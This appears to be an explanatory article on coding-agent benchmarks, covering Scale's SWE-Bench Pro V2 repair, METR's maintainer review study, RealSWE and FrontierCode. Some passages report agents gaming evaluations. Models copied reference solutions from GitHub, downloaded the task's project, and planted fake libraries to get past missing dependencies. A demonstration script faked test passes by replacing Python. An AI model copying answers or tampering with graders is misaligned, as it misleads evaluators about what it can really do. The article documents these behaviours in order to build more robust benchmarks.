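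Low-coverage tests make a task easier, which accounts for some of these passes but not all. Even if the model passed every task whose main flaw was low coverage, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other flaws by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers' count. As with SWE-bench Verified, an agent can guess or recall a detail that the prompt omits, and Aggarwal and Hu add that it can sometimes infer the detail from the repository. Overly strict tests therefore lower scores but don't reduce them to zero. On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best public entries solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

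Agents also copied answers. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark for Scale and found, in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, that one frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had added almost 16 percentage points to its score. Copying may also have distorted rankings. The Decoder reported that when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, so copying may explain only part of the change.

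A score of 80% could therefore be too high or too low for a model, depending on which flaws affected that model most. Scores kept rising after the audit. Morph, which sells coding tools, noted a reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. By the same arithmetic, that model must have passed at least 126 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agent review flagged as broken.

### Scale's repair

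In the same month, Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired set of the public tasks built with another AI company, Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

The work took three rounds and a final review. In the first round, the team fixed 40 container images, the packaged environments in which agents work. In the second, an automated audit flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised the prompts to match the tests until about 700 tasks passed the audit. In the third, two further audits still flagged 200 tasks.

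In the first of these audits, a model compared each prompt with the tests and the reference solution, without running anything, and a human auditor reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. In the second, the team ran four combinations of model and scaffold on every task and used another model to judge whether the agent or the task was at fault in the failed runs. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first audit had not flagged. Some flaws became visible only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.

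Twenty-three contracted engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing every flag, with each engineer working in a programming language they write professionally. They recorded whether each claim was correct and cited the line that proved it. Flags that looked serious got a second independent review and a third from the project team. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks. On 26 of those tasks, the models had claimed that the prompt gave away the solution, so they were especially unreliable on that question.

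The engineers' rule for repairs was that the prompt had to state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the reference solution produces it. They never changed a test to fit a prompt, and they normally discarded a task if its tests were at fault. One discarded task asks for a cache, which stores recent results to avoid repeating work. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

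Another way to repair an overly strict test is to loosen it. This keeps the prompt closer to a real request and accepts more of the solutions developers might write, but it can also accept wrong ones. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict tests they had found in SWE-bench Verified, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed, and 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and in four of these tasks the solutions they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Scale's rule avoids this risk by keeping the tests fixed, but it requires longer prompts that specify more of what the agent would otherwise decide.

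### Blind re-implementation

Scale's engineers also had to show that a rewritten prompt was sufficient, using a check called blind re-implementation. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

One repaired task comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws. The agent has to make vuls list the applications on a Mac. A hidden test includes an application stored as `Sample.app` whose name vuls can't read, and the required result is `Sample`. The original prompt had no instruction to remove the ending. Agents reported `Sample.app` or an error text, and every agent set-up tried on the original version failed. The new prompt includes an instruction to use the directory name without `.app`, and all five systems that Dan and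 colleagues tried then solved the task. They describe 27 repaired prompts in this way. For 18 of those 27 tasks, every earlier set-up had failed, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 18.

The blind attempt avoids a weakness of the 2024 screening, in which reviewers could see the fix. Someone who writes the code without seeing the fix is more likely to get the ending wrong and expose the gap.

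One successful attempt is weak evidence that the tests accept every correct solution. If they accept only 70% of the correct solutions engineers might write, a single blind attempt will pass 70% of the time and the flaw will go unnoticed. Two independent attempts would both pass 49% of the time. A blind attempt also can't show whether the tests accept wrong solutions, because the engineer is trying to write a correct one.

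It is also unclear how many prompts went through this check. Dan and colleagues say in their summary that a second engineer verified every revised instruction, but the final review changed another 116 prompts, and they mention no further blind attempts in describing that review.

### The locked protocol

Dan and colleagues also changed how the benchmark runs, because repairing the tasks would not have stopped agents from copying answers or tampering with the grader. They removed the project history that could reveal the fix and cut off the network while the agent works, except for its connection to the model. When they left the network open for comparison, 32 of Claude Opus 5's 642 runs contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the project that the task came from.

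The old grader ran in the same container the agent had just used, and it restored the test files but not the programs that run them. To demonstrate the problem, the team wrote a script that got full credit by replacing Python itself with a program that prints "PASSED", without touching the project's code. Some real agents took a related shortcut when they couldn't download a library they needed. They built a fake version in the folder where downloaded libraries are stored. The new protocol saves only the agent's changes to the project, applies them to a fresh copy of the container and runs the tests there. Solutions that relied on the fake libraries failed because those libraries were not among the saved changes. An agent could still put a forgery inside the project, so the team searches for those separately.

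Tighter controls can also make a grader reject correct solutions. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) note that running the reference solution validates a grader only for that solution. They tested a grader that had no network access and relied on a stored set of libraries based on the reference solution. On a small group of tasks chosen as likely to cause trouble, it rejected 6 of 15 solutions that had previously passed, because they used library versions missing from the set. All six passed once the researchers supplied those versions. In V2, 32 tasks download libraries during their tests, so it restores network access for grading after the agent has finished, which avoids this problem.

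### Why V2 changed more tasks than OpenAI called broken

Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 tasks, about twice as many as either of OpenAI's reviews had marked as broken. They assign each task to one category, according to its main change:

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grader or environment fault | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement in the tests but not in the prompt | 119 | 22 |
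| Tests that check too little or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Prompt that gives away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Prompt that contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

More than half of the changes concern the grader or the environment, a category missing from OpenAI's list. In four projects written in Go, for example, the grader ran the whole project's tests when it needed only a few, and could run out of memory or time. Separately, when a correct solution updated the same test data as the hidden tests, the shared grader couldn't install those tests and recorded a failure. This fault affected 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3, and reviewers couldn't have found it by reading only the prompt and tests.

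A repaired task wasn't necessarily broken, because Dan and colleagues count a task as repaired if any of its own files changed. They say their 15 miscellaneous edits fixed no defect. Excluding the miscellaneous edits and the grader faults leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the original set. That share is close to OpenAI's estimate, but the two teams may have picked different tasks. Also, 22 of the 212 have prompts that reveal too much, which OpenAI didn't list as a separate flaw.

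The repair also shows how much an initial filter can miss, and OpenAI's count depends on the same kind of filter. Of the 119 repaired tasks with an unstated requirement, only 25 came from flags that the engineers had confirmed, while the other 94 came from the final review of the whole set. Some of those 94 may not have needed the edit, because a good agent would have worked out the requirement anyway. But if even a third did, the audits had missed more of these tasks than they had caught.

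OpenAI had an incentive to find fault with the benchmark, because its own GPT-5.5 trailed Anthropic's models on it. But Scale, which had an incentive to defend its work, still changed most of the tasks.

### Scores on the repaired set

Dan and colleagues tested eleven systems, each a combination of a model, its effort setting and a scaffold. They also selected a Hard split of 51 tasks. A task qualified if at least two of five model families had failed it, and experts removed three of the 54 candidates. These are six of the results:

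| Model and scaffold | All 642 tasks | Hard split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3, mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus 5 fails only four tasks on the full set. The 51-task Hard split separates weaker systems from stronger ones. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are practically tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solves 30. The Hard split can't rank the leaders, though, because each task is worth about two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's score runs from about 79% to 96%. Opus 5 solves 50 of the hard tasks and its interval starts at about 90%, so the two intervals overlap.

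The scaffold also affects some results. The open-weight model Inkling scored between 84.1% and 91.6% on the full set, depending on which of three scaffolds it used. Scores for two stronger open-weight models varied by less than two points. A small score difference between systems that use different scaffolds is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the models.

Every task now has at least one passing solution from an agent, so none is impossible. This supports the repair's main achievement, which is that a failure on V2 is much more likely to be caused by the agent. Dan and colleagues suggest using the benchmark to compare cheaper models and to detect when a new version of a coding tool has got worse. Both uses seem reasonable because they depend mostly on trusting failures.

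The successes are harder to trust, because the team paid less attention to them during the repair. One third-round audit examined only failed runs. It gave the team a good chance of finding tasks where a strong agent's correct solution had failed, and of repairing or removing them, but it could not reveal wrong solutions that had passed. The other audit did search for untested behaviour, but only by reading. The team removed 33 tasks for insufficient tests and added a single check to one other. It did not try to strengthen the tests across the set, as Yu and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 also took part in the failure audit, so the team had looked for unfair tasks partly by examining that model's failures. The 99.4% may therefore be somewhat too high.

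Memorized fixes may have raised the scores too. The public fixes are older than the models in the comparison, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't prevent memorization. Scale's private tasks, which use startups' code, offer a partial check. In the original tests, GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% on the public set and 15.7% on the private one, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Memorization could explain some of the gap, but the private tasks may also be harder. V2 repairs only the public set, so it doesn't update this comparison.

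The repair also made some tasks easier in a way unrelated to fairness. A developer who works on vuls might ask a colleague what to do with the `.app` ending, or decide and defend the choice in review. In V2 the prompt supplies the answer, and the agent gets credit for carrying it out. The tests still don't check whether the project's maintainers would want the resulting code.

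## Checking scores against real work: METR's maintainer study and RealSWE

Two studies from 2026 tested how well benchmark scores carry over to everyday software work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, kept the prompts of SWE-bench Verified but had project maintainers judge the code that passed the benchmark's tests. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) kept the tests but rewrote the prompts to resemble the requests developers type to coding agents.

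### Four maintainers review 296 patches

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers by email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' test scores on the 95 tasks were close to their scores on the full benchmark, so the sample was not unusually easy or hard.

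The maintainers reviewed all 265 usable patches that had passed the tests. The number per model ranged from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other 31 of the 296 patches had apparently failed the tests, and METR used them for a separate check.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue, and maintainers reviewed the patch on GitHub much as they would any pull request. They either accepted it or requested changes, giving the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. They knew that some patches came from people but not which ones, though METR concedes that they may have guessed from the style or recognised a fix from their own project. Each maintainer saw several attempts at the same task, and METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

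Two of METR's choices favoured the models. It deleted leftover debugging files from their patches, and it told reviewers to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the models to write any.

### The human baseline

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the benchmark's human-written reference solutions, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%. But they rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable state, so most of the solutions they rejected must have been close. Their disagreements with the projects' earlier decisions were mostly about finishing touches, and some may also come from standards that have changed since.

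METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of the human rate, 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its normalized score is 34/68, or 50%. This is the usual correction for a grader's errors, with the false rejection rate set to 32% and the false acceptance rate set to zero. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code and never accept bad code. The study can't test either assumption.

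After this correction, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. Maintainers thus accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human changes. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after the correction for noise, but these averages imply a share closer to 40%.

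The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline, so it greatly understates how uncertain the gap is. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would still leave a normalized gap of about 16 to 29 points. The gap also remained when METR counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer put it more than 80% of the way to a mergeable state. By that measure, the models scored roughly half as high as they did when graded by tests.

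METR gave no credit for patches that failed the tests, which would overstate the gap if maintainers would have accepted many of them. The 31 extra reviews covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of those tasks. OpenAI's audit found overly narrow tests far more often, but the two results are compatible. A patch that fails because of an arbitrary function name may also have faults that would lead a maintainer to reject it. Also, METR didn't choose these patches at random, and with 27 tasks the true rate could be as high as 19%.

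### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could reject a patch for three main reasons: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The first two are ordinary false acceptances by the tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Better tests could catch those errors, but a project's conventions are harder to test for.

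The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Maintainers accepted few additional patches from Claude Opus 4, though many of its patches failed only on code quality, while the earlier model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Test scores alone would not show some of these differences. For example, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, despite the gap in code quality.

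Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul interprets the results more sceptically in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). He points out that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and he thinks many complaints about quality come down to personal opinion. The human baseline partly addresses this objection, because a maintainer's taste should count against human code too. But it would not correct for a reviewer who particularly dislikes traits typical of AI code, such as long-windedness.

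METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, and an earlier, smaller study suggests what that instruction left out. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects, and it passed the tests on 38% of them. The staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a task.

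The reviewers in that study were not maintainers of the projects, and there was no human baseline to show how harsh they were. The human changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with 17 in the 2026 sample. But the repair estimate can show that a rejected patch might still save a developer most of the work, which a yes-or-no verdict cannot.

### The weaker finding about progress

METR also estimated how fast the models were improving. Their normalized acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. The gap shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. On scikit-learn tasks, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. METR treats the result as weak evidence.

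A LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better*, goes further and concludes from the same acceptance rates that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its author repeatedly fitted a flat line and a rising line to all the models but one, then used each to predict the acceptance rate of the model left out. The flat line predicted better, with an average squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. This evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, because the errors correspond to typical misses of 10 and 11 percentage points, and with five models such a small difference could easily be chance. Commenters also objected that the sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and ends before Claude Opus 4.5, when many users noticed a jump in quality.

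The main result also depends on the age of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and maintainers might accept more work from newer models. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, has cautioned that rapid progress could quickly close even a two- to tenfold gap, The Decoder reports.

METR also expressed the gap as a difference in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The horizon is clearly shorter with maintainers, but the exact figures are unreliable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. With maintainers, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 minutes, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is over a year older.

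### What the study leaves open

METR's reviews were not fully realistic. Projects normally run automated tests and formatting checks on every pull request, but METR couldn't run these on old versions of the code. It told the maintainers that each patch had passed a test-based grader and asked them to review it without the other checks. The issues were old, and all the patches came from one agent set-up.

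Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas developers normally revise a pull request that needs changes and resubmit it. The human changes in the baseline were the final merged versions. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to satisfy a maintainer, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and conventions.

The normalized gap also varied between projects: 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them could come from the projects or from the reviewers. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers and doesn't report how often two maintainers agree about the same patch.

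That agreement matters to anyone who wants maintainers to grade a benchmark. If one reviewer rejects 32% of acceptable changes, a perfect agent would score 68%. If three maintainers vote, and each independently has a 32% chance of rejecting a good change, the majority would still reject 24% of good changes. A vote would help less if the maintainers share the same objections. For the benchmark FrontierCode, maintainers instead write down their standards as grading rules before anyone submits code.

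### What developers ask for

METR's maintainers judged code that agents had written from complete issue reports, but developers often give agents much shorter prompts. To measure how much shorter, Kim and colleagues used *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have a logging tool publish their conversations with coding agents.

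Kim and colleagues started with 5,851 sessions and took the first request from each, because a benchmark normally gives an agent only one prompt. They kept 1,589 that asked for new code or a bug fix. They then removed more than half of those because they weren't in a user's own words, which left 718 prompts. Most of the removed prompts were plans that the agent Claude Code had generated or text that another tool had inserted.

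They then sorted the contents of each prompt by type. For bug reports, the types were the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the failure, the computer environment and anything else, such as a link. For feature requests, they were the requested feature, the motivation for it and anything else. In 88% of the real prompts, developers gave only the problem or feature, sometimes with a few extras. The same was true of just 7% of the prompts in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Only 5.4% of real bug reports included the desired behaviour, compared with 73.5% in the benchmarks. Only 8.9% of real feature requests included the motivation, compared with 96.1% in the benchmarks.

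### How RealSWE rewrites the prompts

Kim and colleagues built RealSWE from the two existing benchmarks. GPT-5.4 divided each original prompt into the types of information without changing the words. It then rewrote the pieces as casual, direct instructions, the style most common among real users, but left code, error messages and file paths unchanged. The researchers could recombine the pieces into many versions of a task, all with the same codebase, reference solution and hidden tests.

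This works only if the original prompt contains every type of information. That was true of 302 tasks, and the team got another 101 by filling in missing environment details from the task's own set-up. Two people checked samples of each step against written criteria. A second model checked the full set and mostly agreed with them. The team discarded 22 tasks that this model judged badly divided, which left 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. The selected tasks were harder than the rest and had longer reference solutions.

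For the main comparison, each task got one short version, in proportions that match the real prompts. The full request for one Django task is "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." A Sphinx request is to fix an error about duplicate glossary terms that differ only in capitalization, followed by the warning text. It doesn't specify whether the two spellings should count as separate terms or whether only the warning should go away.

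Seven models attempted every task three times with the original prompt and three times with the short one, using the same scaffold:

| Model | Original prompts | Realistic prompts | Change on bug fixes | Change on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 | −2.5 |
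| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model did worse, by 6.4 percentage points on average. Bug fixes fell by 9.1 points and features by 3.7.

Kim and colleagues also report that rankings changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second, but this evidence is weaker. MiMo trailed Qwen3.7 Plus by 1.0 point with the original prompts and led by 0.5 with the short ones. The researchers report a larger, statistically significant shift of 3.7 points, but they got it by counting a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. They also singled out this pair from 21 possible pairs.

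### Missing information matters more than casual wording

To find the cause of the drop, Kim and colleagues tested four of the models on more versions of the tasks. When they changed only the style and kept all the information, average scores stayed the same for bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points for features. None of the individual score changes was statistically significant. They then removed information from the bug reports one type at a time. Removing the extras, the environment details and the steps to reproduce the failure lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Also removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points, and this drop was significant for all four models. Leaving out the motivation for a feature lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was significant for only one model.

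Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overestimate what agents can do with short requests. But part of the drop in scores may come from the grading rather than the agents, because the shortened prompts leave out details that the unchanged hidden tests still check. For example, a test that requires the first diner to pay the spare cent is fair only if the prompt includes that rule.

This problem probably affects the SWE-Bench Pro tasks most, because Kim and colleagues merged Scale's added requirements into the prompt before splitting it. Removing the desired behaviour can therefore remove the requirement that made a strict test fair. This may also help explain why scores fell less on feature tasks. Kim and colleagues point out that a feature request already describes the desired behaviour, so the short version keeps it.

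The choice of tasks may exaggerate the drop as well. RealSWE uses only tasks whose original prompts contain every type of information, so shortening them removes the most. About a quarter of the bug reports in the two source benchmarks never included the desired behaviour. Contamination could make the drop look smaller, because a model that has memorised a fix can fill in what a short prompt omits. The drop might therefore be larger on new tasks. RealSWE also leaves out the leading models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which may be better at inferring what a user wants.

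### Combining the two kinds of realism

METR's study can reveal when a passing solution isn't good enough. RealSWE can't, because it relies on the original tests, but it can reveal how much an agent depends on a detailed prompt, which METR held constant. The two drops in score can't be added together because the studies used different models and tasks, and because a maintainer might accept some of the patches that failed in RealSWE. Having maintainers review those patches would show how much of the drop in RealSWE came from the agents and how much from the tests.

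Both studies also give the agent only one attempt, but developers rarely stop after one. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to an agent's work in 45.7% of their turns, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure, so a short first request may contain only part of the specification.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulated such conversations with newer models. Each of its 72 tasks begins with a request that may be vague, and a model playing the user responds after each attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 did best on the first turn, solving 31.9% of the tasks. By the eighth turn, GPT-6 Astra had solved 81.9%, more than any other agent. A first-turn score is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can achieve with feedback, and it may not even identify the best agent. But the simulated user decides what to reveal partly from the results of hidden tests, which a real user doesn't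 have. A real user may therefore not notice that something is still wrong.

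## FrontierCode: maintainers write the tasks and the grading rules

METR needed a maintainer to read every patch, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for each new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write down their standards in advance so that software could apply them to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark.

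More than 20 developers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects that they help maintain. The developers include maintainers of Celery, which runs background jobs for Python programs, and Mattermost, a chat platform. Each task took over 40 hours, so the whole set took at least 6,000. The time per task was almost nine times what Oliva and colleagues estimate for SWE-bench Verified, though OpenAI's reviewers only had to screen existing tasks.

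The maintainers picked the tasks by hand from chains of related pull requests and from freeform requests, so the tasks fall somewhere between mined and authored ones. Each prompt has a short description, about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, followed by the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style. The agent has to work out everything else from the code, as a new contributor would. RealSWE also used short prompts, but it kept tests that other people had written for longer prompts. In FrontierCode, the person who writes the prompt also writes the grading rules, so they can make the two agree.

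### Six ways to check a patch

Each task has a rubric, a list of weighted grading criteria. The grader checks each criterion with one of six methods, which the bill-splitting task can illustrate:

| Method | What the grader does | In the bill-splitting task |
|---|---|---|
| Injected tests | Adds hidden tests to the project, runs them and removes them | Bills of many sizes must add up |
| Shell command | Runs the project's build, formatting or regression checks | The older tests must still pass |
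| Reversed tests | Runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail | The agent's test must catch the missing cent |
| Adapted tests | Has a model fit the tests to the agent's names and wording, then runs them | The tests call the agent's new function by the name the agent chose |
| Scope limits | Checks which files changed, by how much and where | The fix must stay in the file that splits bills |
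| Model review | Has a model judge the change against a written instruction | The same correction must not appear in four files |

Unlike METR's study, FrontierCode grades the tests that agents write. Running these tests on the unfixed code is an easy way to catch ones that would pass whatever the code did. This check works better for bug fixes than for new features, because any test that calls a newly requested function will fail on the old code, where the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test checks nothing useful.

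Scope limits can list files that the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete. They can also cap the number of changed lines or files, and a model can check whether an edit stayed inside a particular area, such as one function. These limits address a common complaint that coding agents rewrite things nobody asked them to touch. But a maintainer sets the limits with particular solutions in mind, so a sound fix that improves a shared helper function might exceed them.

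The adapted tests address the problem that OpenAI found in the pyreverse task, where the tests imported a function name that the agent could not have known. Lu and colleagues built a tool, mutagent, in which a model edits the tests or the application code until the names and messages match. The tests then run as usual. A model with permission to edit tests may weaken them, and one that edits the application code may fix a bug by accident. Aggarwal and Hu saw wrong solutions pass when a model loosened sound tests in SWE-bench Verified. Lu and colleagues don't report how often mutagent makes such mistakes.

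### One failed blocker, no credit

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover faults that would stop the maintainer from merging a change, such as wrong behaviour, poor performance or edits outside the permitted scope. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability that would not necessarily prevent a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. A solution that meets every blocker passes, and its score is the weighted share of the rubric it satisfies.

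In practice, a FrontierCode score depends almost entirely on the blockers. On 30 June, Cognition (2026) reported on X that Claude Sonnet 5 passed 57.6% of the time on the full set and scored 53.8% on average. If both figures come from the same runs, the average passing solution earned about 93% of the available credit. The model lost 42 points to failed blockers and about four to everything else. Code quality therefore has little effect on the score unless the maintainer makes some aspect of it a blocker.

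Because a solution that fails any blocker scores zero, even rare grading errors can reject many good solutions. If a task has ten blockers and each independently rejects a good solution 2% of the time, 18% of good solutions score zero. With 14 blockers, 25% do. Hidden tests have the same weakness, since a solution must usually pass all of them, but a test at least gives the same result each time it runs on the same code, while a model judging whether code is idiomatic may give different results.

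### A task goes through quality control

Suppose the maintainer of the bill-splitting library is writing a task for FrontierCode. The maintainer first writes down a reason for every criterion in the rubric. Cognition advises using tests for anything a program can check reliably and leaving matters such as readability to a model.

The next step is what Lu and colleagues call a hack report. The author imitates a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a bad solution, such as adding one cent to the first share whenever there is a remainder. If this passes because the tests include only a bill of 10.00, the author adds a test with a bill of 11.00. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, perhaps by giving the spare cents to the last diners. If the grader rejects it, the rubric is too rigid. The bad solutions expose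 false acceptances, which OpenAI's 2024 screening mostly missed.

The author must also write four solutions that aim for different scores between 0 and 100%. One might fail to fix the bug, another might fix it with clumsy repetition, and the other two might differ in readability. If the clumsy version scores as high as a clean one, the weights are wrong. Lu and colleagues added this step because checking solutions one at a time can't show whether a rubric ranks better work above worse work.

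An experienced contributor called a pod lead, who heads a small group of authors, then reviews the task over several rounds. A Cognition researcher joins the author and the pod lead for the final review. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Reviewers can send a task back at any point, and most tasks go through several revisions.

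The main weakness is that one person writes the criteria, the bad solutions and the valid alternatives. A maintainer who finds one way of writing the code obvious is unlikely to think of an alternative that does it differently. Having someone else attempt the task can expose the assumption, as blind re-implementation did for SWE-Bench Pro V2, but FrontierCode's researchers tried only some of the tasks. Lu and colleagues don't say how many, or how often the researchers' solutions passed.

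Lu and colleagues also say that a maintainer would approve any pull request that meets the criteria. They could test this by showing maintainers agents' patches without the grader's verdicts and counting how often the maintainers and the grader agree. They report no such comparison, but it would be useful because maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged, and a rubric reflects only one maintainer's view at one time.

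### The LOG_WARNING task

Lu and colleagues published one task in detail, from the C++ project jsonschema. The agent must write a `LOG_WARNING()` function that adds the prefix `warning:` to a message and always prints it to standard error, the channel programs use for warnings and errors. The prompt requires the agent to use this function for every warning of the form `warning: <message>` in the project.

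Some of those warnings run over several lines. In C++, the `<<` operator sends text to an output stream, and a single statement can send several pieces in a row. The maintainer made it a blocker that every line of a warning must go through one call to the new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only and sent the others directly to `std::cerr`, the usual C++ name for standard error. With an invented message, the two versions look like this:

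```cpp
// Meets the blocker
LOG_WARNING() << "The cache is full.\n"
              << "Delete some files.\n";

// Fails the blocker
LOG_WARNING() << "The cache is full.\n";
std::cerr << "Delete some files.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. They would differ only if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file. The first version would then write the whole message to the file, while the second would still print half of it to the screen.

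There is a good argument that the agent should have known this. Its instructions were to encapsulate all warning logs, and the second line of a warning is still part of the warning. The function returns a stream, so chaining the lines is the natural way to use it. The maintainer can also point to a specific problem the agent's version might cause.

The agent's version is also defensible. The prompt identifies the messages by their prefix, which the later lines lack, and doesn't mention multi-line messages. If the old code printed each line in a separate statement, the agent's version also changes fewer lines, and elsewhere FrontierCode penalises unnecessary changes.

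The maintainer has the better argument about what the code should look like, but a score of zero is harder to justify. In an ordinary review, the maintainer could ask the contributor to join the lines, which would take a minute. FrontierCode gives the agent the same score as if it had never written the function. Running each model five times doesn't help, because Claude Opus 4.8 made the same choice consistently.

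### When an unstated expectation is fair

Requiring the function name in the pyreverse task and the exact deprecation warning in the scikit-learn task was plainly unfair, because an agent could not have deduced either. An unstated expectation is easier to defend if a careful developer could infer it from the prompt and the code, and if the maintainer can explain what harm ignoring it would do. The LOG_WARNING blocker arguably meets both conditions.

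Cognition relied more heavily on such expectations in version 2.0 of the benchmark, released in October. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes "thoroughness" criteria, which require correct behaviour that the prompt doesn't spell out but an agent should be able to infer. For example, if a prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both.

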